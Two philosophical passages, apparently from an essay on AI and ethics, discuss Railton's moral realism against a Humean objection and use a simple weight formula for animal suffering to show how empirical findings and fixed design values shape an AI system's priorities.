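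A Humean objection is that even if Railton is right about which arrangements are unjust, someone could know this and not care. Railton agrees that morality doesn't give all rational agents a reason to act regardless of their desires, but he holds that even a person with knavish desires has moral obligations. That may be a satisfying answer about people, but with an AI system we also want to know what it will do. A system could forecast next year's unrest accurately and still not tend to mention the injustice behind it, unless it had been trained to.

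Outcomes can still teach part of a weight. Suppose that

*w* = *s* × *r*

where *s* is how intensely animals suffer compared with people in a similar situation, and *r* is how much a given amount of suffering counts when an animal feels it. Experiments bear on *s*. If someone sets *r* at 0.2 and believes that *s* is 0.1, then *w* is 0.02, and problem C gets about 3 percentage points too much attention. If new research persuades them that *s* is 0.8, *w* becomes 0.16, and C is neglected by nearly 9 points. Their values are the same as before, and a measurement has revealed a neglected problem. A system with no human text could do that research and might do it better than we can, because it wouldn't share our habit of finding some animals more appealing than others. But if its designers had set *r* at 0, no discovery about animals' suffering would change its answer.
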